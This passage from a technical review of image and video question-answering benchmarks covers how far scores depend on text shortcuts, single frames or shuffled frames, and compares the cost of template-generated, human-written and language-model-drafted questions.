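| Two possible answers | 58.1% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 49.1% |
| Open | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| All | 47.4% | 47.0% | 42.1% | 40.1% |

On open questions, the gap between scores with and without the video grew from 0.7 to 5.1 points. On questions with two possible answers, HCRN did no better than chance with or without the video, so nearly all of its earlier success on them had come from the text.

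AGQA's engine can lengthen a question by adding time limits or by replacing "bottle" with "the object they were holding last". Accuracy on AGQA fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. Because the networks tested barely used the video, this drop doesn't show that longer questions require more of it. The networks may have had more trouble with the longer sentences.

### People's questions about real footage

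NExT-QA (2021) consists of human-written questions about why and in what order things happen in 5,440 videos, which average 44 seconds. *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) reports that 48% of the questions are about causes and 29% are about time. One question is why the shortest of a group of girls covered her mouth towards the end. Each question has five answer options, which *TraveLER* (2024) describes as often similarly plausible.

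Such a question can still have an obvious answer. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) shows examples from NExT-QA that a person can sensibly answer without watching the video. *ATM* (2023) classed 16,451 of the 34,132 training questions as insensitive to time because they lack words such as "before" and "after". This test is crude, because fewer than a quarter of NExT-QA's questions are purely descriptive, so *ATM* must have classed many "why" and "how" questions as insensitive to time.

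*Perception Test* (2023) uses videos planned and filmed for the benchmark. It is partly modelled on CLEVRER and tests the same four types of reasoning. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) describes three of Perception Test's multiple-choice question types: following a hidden object as in a shell game, counting repeated actions, and recalling a sequence of letters. Filming to a plan gives designers some of the control of a simulator. In a shell game, for instance, the last frame shows only identical cups, so a model has to follow the shuffling.

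An extension of the benchmark has human-annotated questions about videos of walks lasting an hour or longer, with five options each. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) reports 78.0% accuracy for the best entry in its annual contest and 99.6% for people. The test set has only 59 questions, so one more correct answer would add 1.7 points. The two best entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro to caption short segments and then reasoned about the captions.

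A language model drafted the questions and answer options for *EgoSchema* (2023), and people checked them in two rounds. The three-minute clips come from cameras people wore during daily activities. When the benchmark came out, people scored 76% and the models tested scored below 33%, while guessing among the five options gives 20%. Its makers expected a few mislabelled or badly formed questions to remain, which may partly explain why people did not score higher.

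People selected the videos and wrote all the questions for *Video-MME* (2024). According to *OmniVideo-R1* (2026), the benchmark has 900 videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and 2,700 multiple-choice questions. Subtitles and sound improve models' scores, so a model can get some information from speech instead of the pictures.

### Written reasoning steps in MINERVA

When a model picks the right option, it may have found the evidence, eliminated the other options or made a lucky guess. In *MINERVA*, Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by having annotators write down how to reach each answer. The annotators wrote 1,515 questions about 223 videos, including short films, sports and lectures. The videos average 12 minutes, and the longest runs for about 100 minutes. Each question has five options and requires at least two skills, such as counting and reading.

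The written steps average 92 words, and nearly all of them include timestamps. One question, which can't be answered from a single frame, asks how long a woman would take to knead her dough at twice the speed. The annotator notes that she works from 1:11 to 2:40, which is 89 seconds, so the answer is 45 seconds.

Given only the question and options, GPT-4o scored 19.6%, about the same as guessing. Adding a transcript of the speech raised its score to 29.2%. The score without the transcript is low partly because Nagrani and colleagues used GPT-4o and three other models to filter out questions that models could answer from text alone. With the video, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.2%, and people who had not written the questions scored 92.5%.

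Annotators also graded 400 of the models' explanations from 0 to 1, and found that the models had more trouble with the video than with the reasoning. The average scores were 0.44 for finding the right part of the video, 0.63 for recognising what it shows, 0.73 for completeness and 0.77 for logic.

Some right answers came with reasoning that could not have produced them, but ordinary multiple-choice scoring still gives them full marks. One question asks for the sum of the numbers printed on an electrical connector, which is 348.34. One model guessed some digits from the product's name instead of reading the numbers, added them up to 8, and then chose 348.34 as the "closest matching option". Another model correctly counted 11 passing cars, but said it had watched a part of the video seven minutes after the relevant one.

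*VLX-VR* (2026), which introduces a model for video reasoning, still uses MINERVA as its main benchmark because the model's reasoning steps can be checked against the benchmark's written steps.

### Single frames and shuffled frames

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines two measures of how much a score depends on time:

multi-frame gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with one frame

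order gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with the frames shuffled

If a model scores 60% with the full video, 45% with one frame and 58% with shuffled frames, its multi-frame gain is 15 points and its order gain is 2. The model relies on having several frames but very little on their order.

Results like this are common. *What Happens When* (2025) tested two sizes of the model LLaVA-OneVision on nine benchmarks, and both kept over 82% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They sampled up to 300 questions from each and gave models more information in stages, starting with only the answer options. They say a benchmark "breaks" at the first stage where a model scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's normal score on 32 frames.

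| Information given | Benchmarks that break |
|---|---|
| Options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |

Only 38 of the 115 benchmarks passed every stage, including the last, which used shuffled frames or a short part of the video. A benchmark can also fail because it is too hard. If Gemini scores close to chance with the video, a model that guesses will score within five points of it.

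A single frame was a weaker shortcut than the captions. Of the 78 benchmarks with full results at that stage, Gemini came within five points of its normal score on 8 with one frame and on 23 with captions. One frame typically raised the score only 3.3 points above the score with no video. But on the 51 benchmarks with full results at the last stage, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. On many of these benchmarks, models seem to make little use of the order of the frames.

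The share of accuracy that a model keeps can be misleading, because some correct answers are guesses. With five options, a model that falls from 60% to 20% keeps a third of its accuracy but does no better than chance. This matters less when the share is as high as 96%, since a fall from 60% to 57.6% is small whether or not chance is subtracted.

A benchmark meant to test temporal reasoning may not require the frames to be in order. On six of 15 benchmarks whose makers claim to test temporal reasoning, models kept over 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. However, seven of the 15 reached the last stage, and on six of these the models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy.

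Song and colleagues also found that 34% of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 fail as visual tests because models can answer from the text alone, compared with 19% of earlier ones. They suggest that language models now help write many of the questions and leave clues in the text. The trend is uncertain because the audit includes only 26 earlier benchmarks, five of which make up the 19%.

Designers can make a benchmark that resists these shortcuts. On *TimeBlind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 52.2% with one frame, 47.3% with only the text and 49.6% with shuffled frames, all close to chance. For *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events, the researchers tested models with the frames shuffled and with the frames that show the event removed. Removing those frames lowered three models' accuracy by 8 to 15 points on a subset of 300 questions, while shuffling all the frames lowered it by 2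 to 8 points on the full set. The three models had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 18% to 27% to begin with.

Shuffling may also leave clues to the original order. A timestamp that stays with its frame still shows when the frame occurred, so *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* changes the timestamps separately from the pictures. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), a set of computer-generated videos, has an on-screen clock that remains readable after shuffling. Without the questions that refer to the clock, the order gains for three models were 9.9, 8.9 and 1.8 points. The paper cautions that a gain near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores time.

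### How much footage an answer needs

Questions about hour-long videos may concern things that are visible for only a few seconds. *EgoSchema* measures how much footage a question requires with a temporal certificate, the amount a person needs to see to be sure that the answer is right. If a question about a two-hour film concerns one five-second shot, its certificate is five seconds long. In a comparison of 15 datasets, EgoSchema's certificates were about 5.7 times as long as those of the dataset with the next-longest certificates, although its clips last only three minutes.

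The certificate is based on what people need, and a model may need less. *TempCore* (2025) tested how much a model's answer depends on which frames it receives. A good choice of frames clearly mattered for 5.6% of questions on MVBench (a benchmark of short videos), 8% on NExT-QA, and 36.0% on MLVU (a benchmark of long videos). Choosing the most helpful frames raised accuracy from 58.9% to 68.0% on NExT-QA and from 46.4% to 73.9% on Video-MME. Longer videos therefore seem to require more searching, although some of the most helpful frames may merely have biased the model towards the right option.

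Song and colleagues tested models on shortened videos. With one continuous tenth of a video, models kept a median of 78% of their accuracy, and with either half they kept 92%. If either half is nearly enough, the evidence must often appear in both halves, or the models must be able to guess from the text and the general scene.

They also increased the number of frames. Among 30 benchmarks with videos averaging at least five minutes, scores rose by five points or more on 18 as the number of frames increased from 32 towards 600, and were still rising on nine at 600. On MINERVA, going from 64 frames to 250 raised GPT-4o's score from 39.7% to 45.5%. A model given too few frames may miss the evidence, so a low score on a long video can reflect the frame sampling as much as the model's understanding.

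A question's word count is a poor guide to how much footage it covers. *LF-VideoQA* compares the lengths of questions and answers in many benchmarks. These include ActivityNet-QA, LongVideoBench and Neptune, which are general tests of longer videos, and MoVQA, which is about films. For multiple-choice questions, it uses the length of the correct option as the answer length.

| Benchmark | Average video | Words per question | Words per answer |
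|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-QA | 3 minutes | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| NExT-QA | 44 seconds | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| Neptune | 2.5 minutes | 16.3 | 29.5 |
| LongVideoBench | 7.9 minutes | 43.5 | 8.3 |
| Video-MME | 17 minutes | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| MoVQA | 126 minutes | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| *LF-VideoQA* | 116 minutes | 16.3 | 61.0 |

LongVideoBench has by far the longest questions, but its videos are shorter than Video-MME's. MoVQA's questions about whole films are no longer than NExT-QA's questions about 44-second clips.

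### The benchmarks of 2026

The multiple-choice versions of at least two earlier tests, EgoSchema and NExT-QA, are now largely solved. Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash beat the 76% that people scored on EgoSchema in 2023 and scored even higher on NExT-QA. However, it could answer over 40% of the questions in each test without the videos.

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) responds to what it calls the increasing saturation of existing benchmarks. Twelve annotators wrote 3,200 questions about 800 videos, four per video, each with eight answer options. Models drafted the wrong options, and the annotators refined them by hand. Most of the videos date from 2025 or later, so they are less likely to be in models' training data. The benchmark also excludes questions that Gemini-3-Pro could answer from the text alone.

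The four questions about a video are scored as a group, which gives a model more credit for answering all of them correctly. In some groups the questions test the same ability in different ways, and a model that answers N of them correctly scores (N/4)², so three right answers earn 0.56 instead of 0.75. In other groups the questions are steps towards a conclusion, and answers after the first mistake don't count.

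Gemini-3-Pro scored 49.4 by this method and people scored 90.7. In ordinary accuracy, Gemini scored 66.1% and people 94.9%. The makers interpret Gemini's drop from 66.1 to 49.4 as a sign of inconsistency, but the formula would produce much the same drop for any model with that accuracy. If a model has a 66.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its expected score on a group of the first kind is

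0.661² + (0.661 × 0.339) / 4 = 0.493

and Gemini's actual score on those groups was 50.8. The group score makes the gap between Gemini and people look wider without adding much information about consistency.

Song and colleagues built their own test from existing questions. They collected about half a million from 112 of the benchmarks they had audited, removed those that small models could answer with a shortcut, and selected 840 of the hardest. Some models received a fixed set of frames, while others were agents that could search the video with tools, for example by zooming in on a frame.

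| Model | With the video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model tested | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Three agents beat the human volunteers by at least 15 points. On questions that Claude Opus 5 attempted both with and without tools, it scored 19.8 points higher with them, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right moment in the video. However, Song and colleagues used small open models to remove easy questions, which probably lowered the scores of similar models, and used Claude Opus 5 to check the answers, which may have favoured Claude.

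Few of the new benchmarks require long answers. *Kairos* (2026) poses the same 2,870 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form, because a model may recognise an answer it could not produce. *MMOU* adds a free-text version of its multiple-choice test and uses a model to grade each answer for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and clarity.

*LF-VideoQA* has the longest answers of the benchmarks in its own comparison. A language model wrote its 6,327 questions from the screenplays of 94 recent films. They ask what a character knows or believes, as in "At Wade's apartment, how has Logan's trust in Wade evolved since recruitment?" The answer depends on a promise in minute 35, a confession in minute 61 and a discovery in minute 112. Two people reviewed a sample of 150 questions, and both would have kept 83% of them.

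The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if an answer omits required claims or contradicts the screenplay. These are the results for Qwen3.6, an open model:

| Information given | F1 |
|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.505 |
| Video and subtitles | 0.304 |
| Captions of the video, and subtitles | 0.244 |
| Subtitles only | 0.165 |
| Video without sound or subtitles | 0.099 |

Scores with the video are nearly double those with subtitles alone, so these questions depend on what the film shows. But even with the screenplay, the model left out many required claims, which suggests that low scores are partly due to incomplete answers.

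The results by question type give some idea of whether widely spread evidence makes a question harder. The last column gives Qwen3.6's score with the video and subtitles.

| Subject of the question | Minutes from first to last relevant scene | Required claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a character accepts something they are told | 4 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| How a character learned a fact | 5 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
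| Which events led a character to a belief | 15 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| When and how a character's understanding changed | 24 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| The order in which a character learned several facts | 52 | 4.1 | 0.19 |
| How a character's view of another changed | 60 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| What a character learns over the whole film | 68 | 4.7 | 0.25 |

Scores tend to be lower when the scenes are further apart, but the model did as well on questions about changing views of another character, which span an hour, as on questions about the source of a single fact, which span five minutes. Questions that require four or more claims all have low scores, even when their evidence lies within 15 minutes, so the number of claims may matter as much as the time the evidence spans.

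## What each kind of question costs, and methods that mix them

Setting up a template engine is expensive because someone has to label the scenes or build a simulator, and write the templates and functions. After that, a program can produce another million questions at very little cost. Free-text questions need less preparation, but people have to write, answer and check every one.

### The labelling behind GQA

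GQA's questions were cheap to produce partly because other researchers had already paid for most of the labels. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes how crowd workers labelled about 108,000 photographs. Workers drew boxes around parts of each photograph and wrote descriptions of them, such as "yellow fire hydrant", until each photograph had 50. Other workers marked the objects in each description and added their attributes and relations. A program combined the results into one scene graph per photograph, and workers confirmed whether overlapping boxes showed the same object. The process started with written descriptions because workers who labelled relations directly from the picture mostly recorded easy ones, such as a man wearing a shirt.

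More than 33,000 people completed about 800,000 tasks for Visual Genome and could earn $6 to $8 an hour. Collection took six months, after 15 months of trials. Some of the tasks produced the dataset's 1.7 million human-written question-answer pairs, so GQA did not depend on all of this work.

GQA's engine generated 22.7 million questions, about 28 for each Visual Genome task. After balancing, 1.7 million remained, about two per task. Balancing therefore multiplied the labelling effort per question by about 13. The loss was smaller than this increase suggests, because the discarded questions took almost no effort to generate and covered the same photographs as those kept.

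A simulator like CLEVR's avoids the labelling, so another scene costs only computing time.

### What people's questions cost

Agrawal and colleagues collected 13 answers for each of the roughly 760,000 questions in the 2015 dataset, or about 9.9 million answers in total. Ten of the 13 came from people who saw the picture. The other three came from people who did not see it, and these answers supplied plausible wrong options for the multiple-choice version. Writing the question was therefore only one of 14 contributions to each item.

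VQA v2 added about 479,000 photographs with ten answers each, or 4.8 million more answers. This raised the entropy of the answers within each type of question by 56% on average. For another 135,000 questions, workers looked through 24 photographs each time without finding a suitable one. Goyal and colleagues note that letting workers search more photographs might have produced matches for some of these questions, but at a significantly higher cost.

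Neither paper reports its total cost, but some later projects publish their pay rates. For *ChartQA* (2022), Masry, Do and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.60 for a task of three to five minutes. Workers wrote two questions with answers for each chart, so a question cost about $0.30 if each task covered one chart. Workers on *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of social norms, earned $0.40 for watching a short video and choosing the best of several proposed answers. The median time was 76 seconds, so the pay was about $19 an hour.

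Experts take longer. They needed about 10 minutes to label each existing question for *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching images and text, and each check took 4 minutes. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid physicians 20 taka for each medical answer they wrote and 5 taka for each answer they rated.

*MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 questions that experts wrote about videos in fields such as chemistry and dentistry. For each question, an expert picked a concept from a textbook, found a suitable video, and wrote the question, its answer and an explanation. This took 20 minutes and 17 seconds on average, and checking the result took 4 minutes and 12 seconds. The pay was $6 an hour plus $2 for each question written and $0.40 for each one checked, so a question cost about $4.03 to write and $0.82 to check. The videos average only 51 seconds, so watching them can explain little of the writing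 time.

Checking can also take longer than writing. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) lists the hours spent on 5,000 questions about 1,000 videos, none longer than 65 seconds. Each video has one main question and four variants, such as a rewording or a version with a misleading hint.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Trial round | 170 |
| Finding videos and agreeing on them | 794 |
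| Writing main questions, answers and explanations | 1,169 |
| Checks of these by two other people | 1,403 |
| Checks that 80 frames are enough to answer | 672 |
| Writing the variants | 832 |
| Checking the variants | 832 |
| Testing people on the questions | 1,040 |

These add up to about 6,911 hours, although the paper gives a total of 8,227. Either way, each published question took around an hour and a half. Much of the work went into unpublished questions, because annotators wrote 2,338 main questions and only 1,000 were kept. The variants took about 10 minutes each instead of 30, since the annotator already knew the video.

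### Cost per usable question

A simple formula combines these costs:

cost per usable question = (writing cost + number of checks × cost per check) / share kept

Here are two examples with invented numbers:

| | Short image question | Long video question |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cost | $0.30 | $20 |
| Checks | 3 at $0.05 | 2 at $10 |
| Share kept | 90% | 50% |
| Cost per usable question | $0.50 | $80 |

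The calculation is (0.30 + 3 × 0.05) / 0.9 for the image question and (20 + 2 × 10) / 0.5 for the video question. Each check costs much more for the long video because the checker also has to watch the footage.

With MMVU's real figures, the formula gives about $5. Zhao and colleagues dropped only 72 of 3,072 questions, so the share kept is 98%. The true cost was higher because 523 questions needed revision and some went back to their writers for a second round.

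The formula leaves out fixed costs. To include them, a designer can divide them by the number of questions kept and add the result. Fixed costs are nearly the whole cost of templates, and they can be large for human work too. In a video captioning project, *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), training the annotators was the largest single cost.

Checking may also cost more when the writing is poor. The same project pays reviewers $15 for a set of captions that is at least 90% accurate and up to $35 for one that is at most 30% accurate. Poor drafts can therefore raise the cost in two ways, since they take longer to check and fewer of them pass.

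### Rewording templates

People can reword templated questions to make them sound more natural. CLEVR's designers did this cheaply by having crowd workers reword the templates instead of the finished questions, so about 360 sentences were enough for nearly a million questions.

Rewording every question separately would give more variety, but it brings back the work of writing each one. The program still supplies the answer, so there is no need to collect ten answers per question from people, but someone has to check that the new wording hasn't changed the meaning.

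A language model can do the rewording for much less. In *WeaQA*, Banerjee, Gokhale and colleagues (2020) generated about 600,000 questions by applying templates to photo captions, then produced 400,000 more by paraphrasing and by translating questions into another language and back. In a question about a girl, translating it into Spanish and back changed "wearing a backpack" to "carry a backpack", because the Spanish verb *llevar* can mean both. The two questions have different answers if she is holding the backpack in her hand.

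Rewording also doesn't change the answers. Both sets of questions have about 5,000 different answers, so if a program generates too many questions with the answer "two", rewording them won't correct the imbalance.

### Human and machine-made questions about charts

ChartQA contains both human-written and machine-generated questions. Earlier chart benchmarks mostly used templates and charts drawn by software, and one of them, PlotQA, has 28 million questions. Masry and colleagues wanted real charts and more natural questions, so they had crowd workers write 9,608 questions about 4,804 charts. Because this was costly, they used language models to generate another 23,111 questions about 17,141 charts.

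The models worked from summaries that people had written to accompany the charts. One model picked out possible answers in the summary, and another wrote a question for each. Some of the questions made no sense for a chart, such as "What province includes Cape Town?", so a program discarded any question whose answer was not in the chart's data table. In a sample of 1,250 of the remaining questions, 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct. Masry and colleagues then removed the invalid questions from the test set by hand.

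The human-written questions also took work to check. A second worker answered each one, and the two answers matched exactly only 61% of the time. The researchers resolved the mismatches themselves. In a sample of 500, agreement rose to 79% when they allowed for typos and differences such as "3$" and "3 dollars".

The models in the next table all received a data table that a program had extracted from the chart. VL-T5 and VisionTaPas also received the image. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference.

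| Model | Human questions | Machine-made questions |
|---|---|---|
| TaPas | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| T5 | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| VL-T5 | 26.2% | 56.9% |
| VisionTaPas | 29.6% | 61.4% |
| VL-T5, first trained on PlotQA | 40.1% | 63.6% |

The machine-made questions were far easier, probably in large part because the filter kept only questions whose answers were in the data table. A model can often answer these by looking up one value. People were told to ask about calculations and visual features, and 76% of a sample of 300 of their questions required a calculation. The filter removed errors with little effort, but it also removed much of the reasoning, because it would usually discard questions like "How many years does the poverty percentage rose above 11%?", whose answer is a count that may not appear anywhere in the table.

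ChartQA's overall score hides this difference. Each part has 1,250 test questions, so VisionTaPas scores 45.5% overall, which describes its performance on neither part.

Templated questions were still useful for training. VL-T5 gained almost 14 points on the human-written questions when it trained on PlotQA's templated questions before ChartQA. When it trained only on PlotQA, it scored 22.1% on the human-written questions and 19.8% on the machine-generated ones, so PlotQA worked better as pretraining than as a replacement for ChartQA.

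For a later benchmark, *ChartQAPro* (2025), people reviewed the generated questions and removed those that only required reading a value off the chart. This deals with the weakness of ChartQA's machine-made questions, but a person has to review every question.

### Questions from captions

Describing a picture in words makes even human-written questions cheaper. For the same money, Krishna and colleagues got about twenty question-answer pairs from workers who had descriptions of parts of a photograph and eight from workers who had only the photograph. A worker who reads "yellow fire hydrant" can quickly write "What color is the fire hydrant?" but is less likely to ask about anything the description leaves out.

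COCO-QA automated this step with grammar rules, which produced a lot of bad English. Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (2022), in *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*, used language models instead:

1. A program picks possible answers from a caption. For "two bears are laying down on the ice", these include "two", "bears" and "on the ice".
2. A language model writes a question for each answer, such as "How many bears are laying on the ice?"
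3. Another model answers the question from the caption, and a program discards the question if the two answers differ too much.

This method produced about 3.8 million questions from COCO captions and 13.4 million from web captions. Changpinyo and colleagues inspected 800 of each and judged 87.3% of the COCO questions and 66.0% of the web questions valid. Paid workers wrote the COCO captions specifically for the dataset, following careful guidelines, so the better questions also came from more expensive captions.

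The third step is an inexpensive check, but it uses only the caption, so it can't detect errors in the caption or a second group of bears that the caption doesn't mention. It also rejects some good questions. "What are the bears doing?" with the answer "laying" failed because the second model answered "laying down on the ice".

Captions also rarely mention what is absent, so questions generated from them never have the answer "zero". Changpinyo and colleagues therefore took "How many" questions from other captions and changed the answer to zero. Of 200 checked by hand, about 4.5% were wrong because the picture did contain the object.

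Other gaps are harder to fill. Banerjee and colleagues found that about 200 answers in the human-written VQA data never occurred in their caption-based questions, including clock times and the names of sports teams. COCO's captioners were also told not to describe past or future events, or what a person might say, so their captions offer little material for "why" questions.

The questions were still good enough to train on. A model trained only on Changpinyo and colleagues' generated questions scored 61.1% on VQA v2 and 52.1% on GQA. A few million generated questions with some errors may be more useful for training than a small clean set. Errors do more harm in a test set, where a correct model can be marked wrong because a question is invalid.

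### Drafts from a language model

A language model can also draft a multiple-choice question with its answer and wrong options, so people mostly check questions instead of writing them. *EgoSchema* used this approach in 2023, and projects from 2025 and 2026 report very different results.

*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write questions about pairs of images that show different views. *VLRS-Bench* (2026) contains generated questions about satellite and aerial images, and *InsightVQA* (2026) contains generated questions about emotions in pictures. For *HanDyVQA*, Tateno, Kato and colleagues (2025) combined several methods to produce questions about five-second videos of people using their hands. A program filled templates from existing descriptions of the videos, people corrected the questions and wrote the answers, and a language model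 drafted decoy answers for people to improve.

| Benchmark | Questions that people received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* | About 120,000 | 4% kept |
| *VLRS-Bench* | 2,694, after automatic filters had removed over 3,800 | 74% kept |
| Tateno and colleagues | About 12,000 | 92% kept |
| *InsightVQA* | A sample of 7,200 | 93–95% passed on each of three criteria |

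The percentages aren't directly comparable. Tateno and colleagues' annotators could repair a question instead of rejecting it, which helps explain the 92%. The questions in *InsightVQA* had already passed automatic checks, and its three criteria cover the answer, its basis in the image, and the reasoning. If no question failed more than one criterion, only about 82% would pass all three.

In the two-view benchmark, about 70% of the few questions that were kept also needed editing. Some drafts used vague words such as "something" or "item", and others could be answered without the image, such as questions about how many hands a person has.

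Suppose drafts like these are free and the other invented numbers in the formula stay the same. Three checks cost $0.15 for the short image question, so drafting is cheaper than human writing only if people keep more than 30% of the drafts ($0.15 / 0.30 = $0.50). For the long video question, the threshold is 25%. If people kept only 4% of the drafts, each image question would cost $3.75. Rejecting hopeless drafts after a few seconds would lower that figure, but editing the kept drafts would raise it.

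Reviewers may also miss patterns that run through the whole set. Tateno and colleagues had people verify every question and tried to design the options so that no question could be answered from text alone. GPT-4o still scored 41.3% without the video, compared with 19.5% for random guessing and 58.9% with the video. On questions about how someone does something, it scored 50.9% without the video. The average text-only score is about twice chance, though they describe the text-only scores as slightly above chance. Some of the gap may come from general knowledge of how people use tools, and some from clues in the wrong options. The scores leave out questions that GPT-4o declined to answer.

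Having other models check the drafts before people do saves human time. For *MMOOC* (2026), which includes questions that can't be answered from the picture, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each classified every question as answerable or unanswerable. The researchers kept only the questions on which all three agreed, and people then reviewed every one. This filter may remove valid but difficult questions, and the three models may make the same mistakes because they all come from OpenAI.

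*DatBench* uses a model to check existing questions that every tested model got wrong, and instructs it to discard a question when in doubt. Many such questions probably have faulty answers, but the rule will also discard some that are merely too hard for the model doing the checking.

Choosing questions that models fail can select unclear questions as well as hard ones. In pilot work for *HumanSightBench* (2026), many apparent failures of perception came from unclear questions. *HumanSightBench* rewrote these questions until independent annotators gave consistent answers, and had ordinary people attempt every question. It applied a model-based difficulty filter only after these checks, which makes a question less likely to count as hard because it is badly written.

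### Fresh questions for each test

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Designers can use a template engine to generate new scenes and questions for each test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. CLEVR's public generator can already do this, and it mainly takes computing time.

Puzzles suit this approach because a solver can calculate the answers. VRQABench, from *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026), has multiple-choice questions about mazes and about Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes into place. It was not designed to produce new questions on demand, and people removed ambiguous puzzles, invalid wording and implausible options. A benchmark that generated its questions just before each test would have to prevent these faults in the program itself or have the new questions checked every time.

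Generating new questions does not stop a model from exploiting patterns in the generator. Brown and colleagues' practice questions came from different rooms than those in VSI-Bench, but training on them still greatly raised a model's score without the video. A developer with access to the generator could produce millions of practice questions.

Fresh questions also make scores harder to compare. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 1,000 random questions has a standard error of

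√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145

or about 1.5 points. Two equally good models tested on separate sets could easily differ by four points. Giving both models the same new set reduces the problem, but then the older model has to take the test again.

Benchmark creators usually protect human-written questions through secrecy. Agrawal and colleagues kept the results on one part of their 2015 test set private, so that a large difference from a model's public score would raise suspicion. Zhao and colleagues keep MMVU's 2,000 test questions hidden. If those questions leaked, replacing them at about $5 each would cost roughly $10,000, before any fixed costs.
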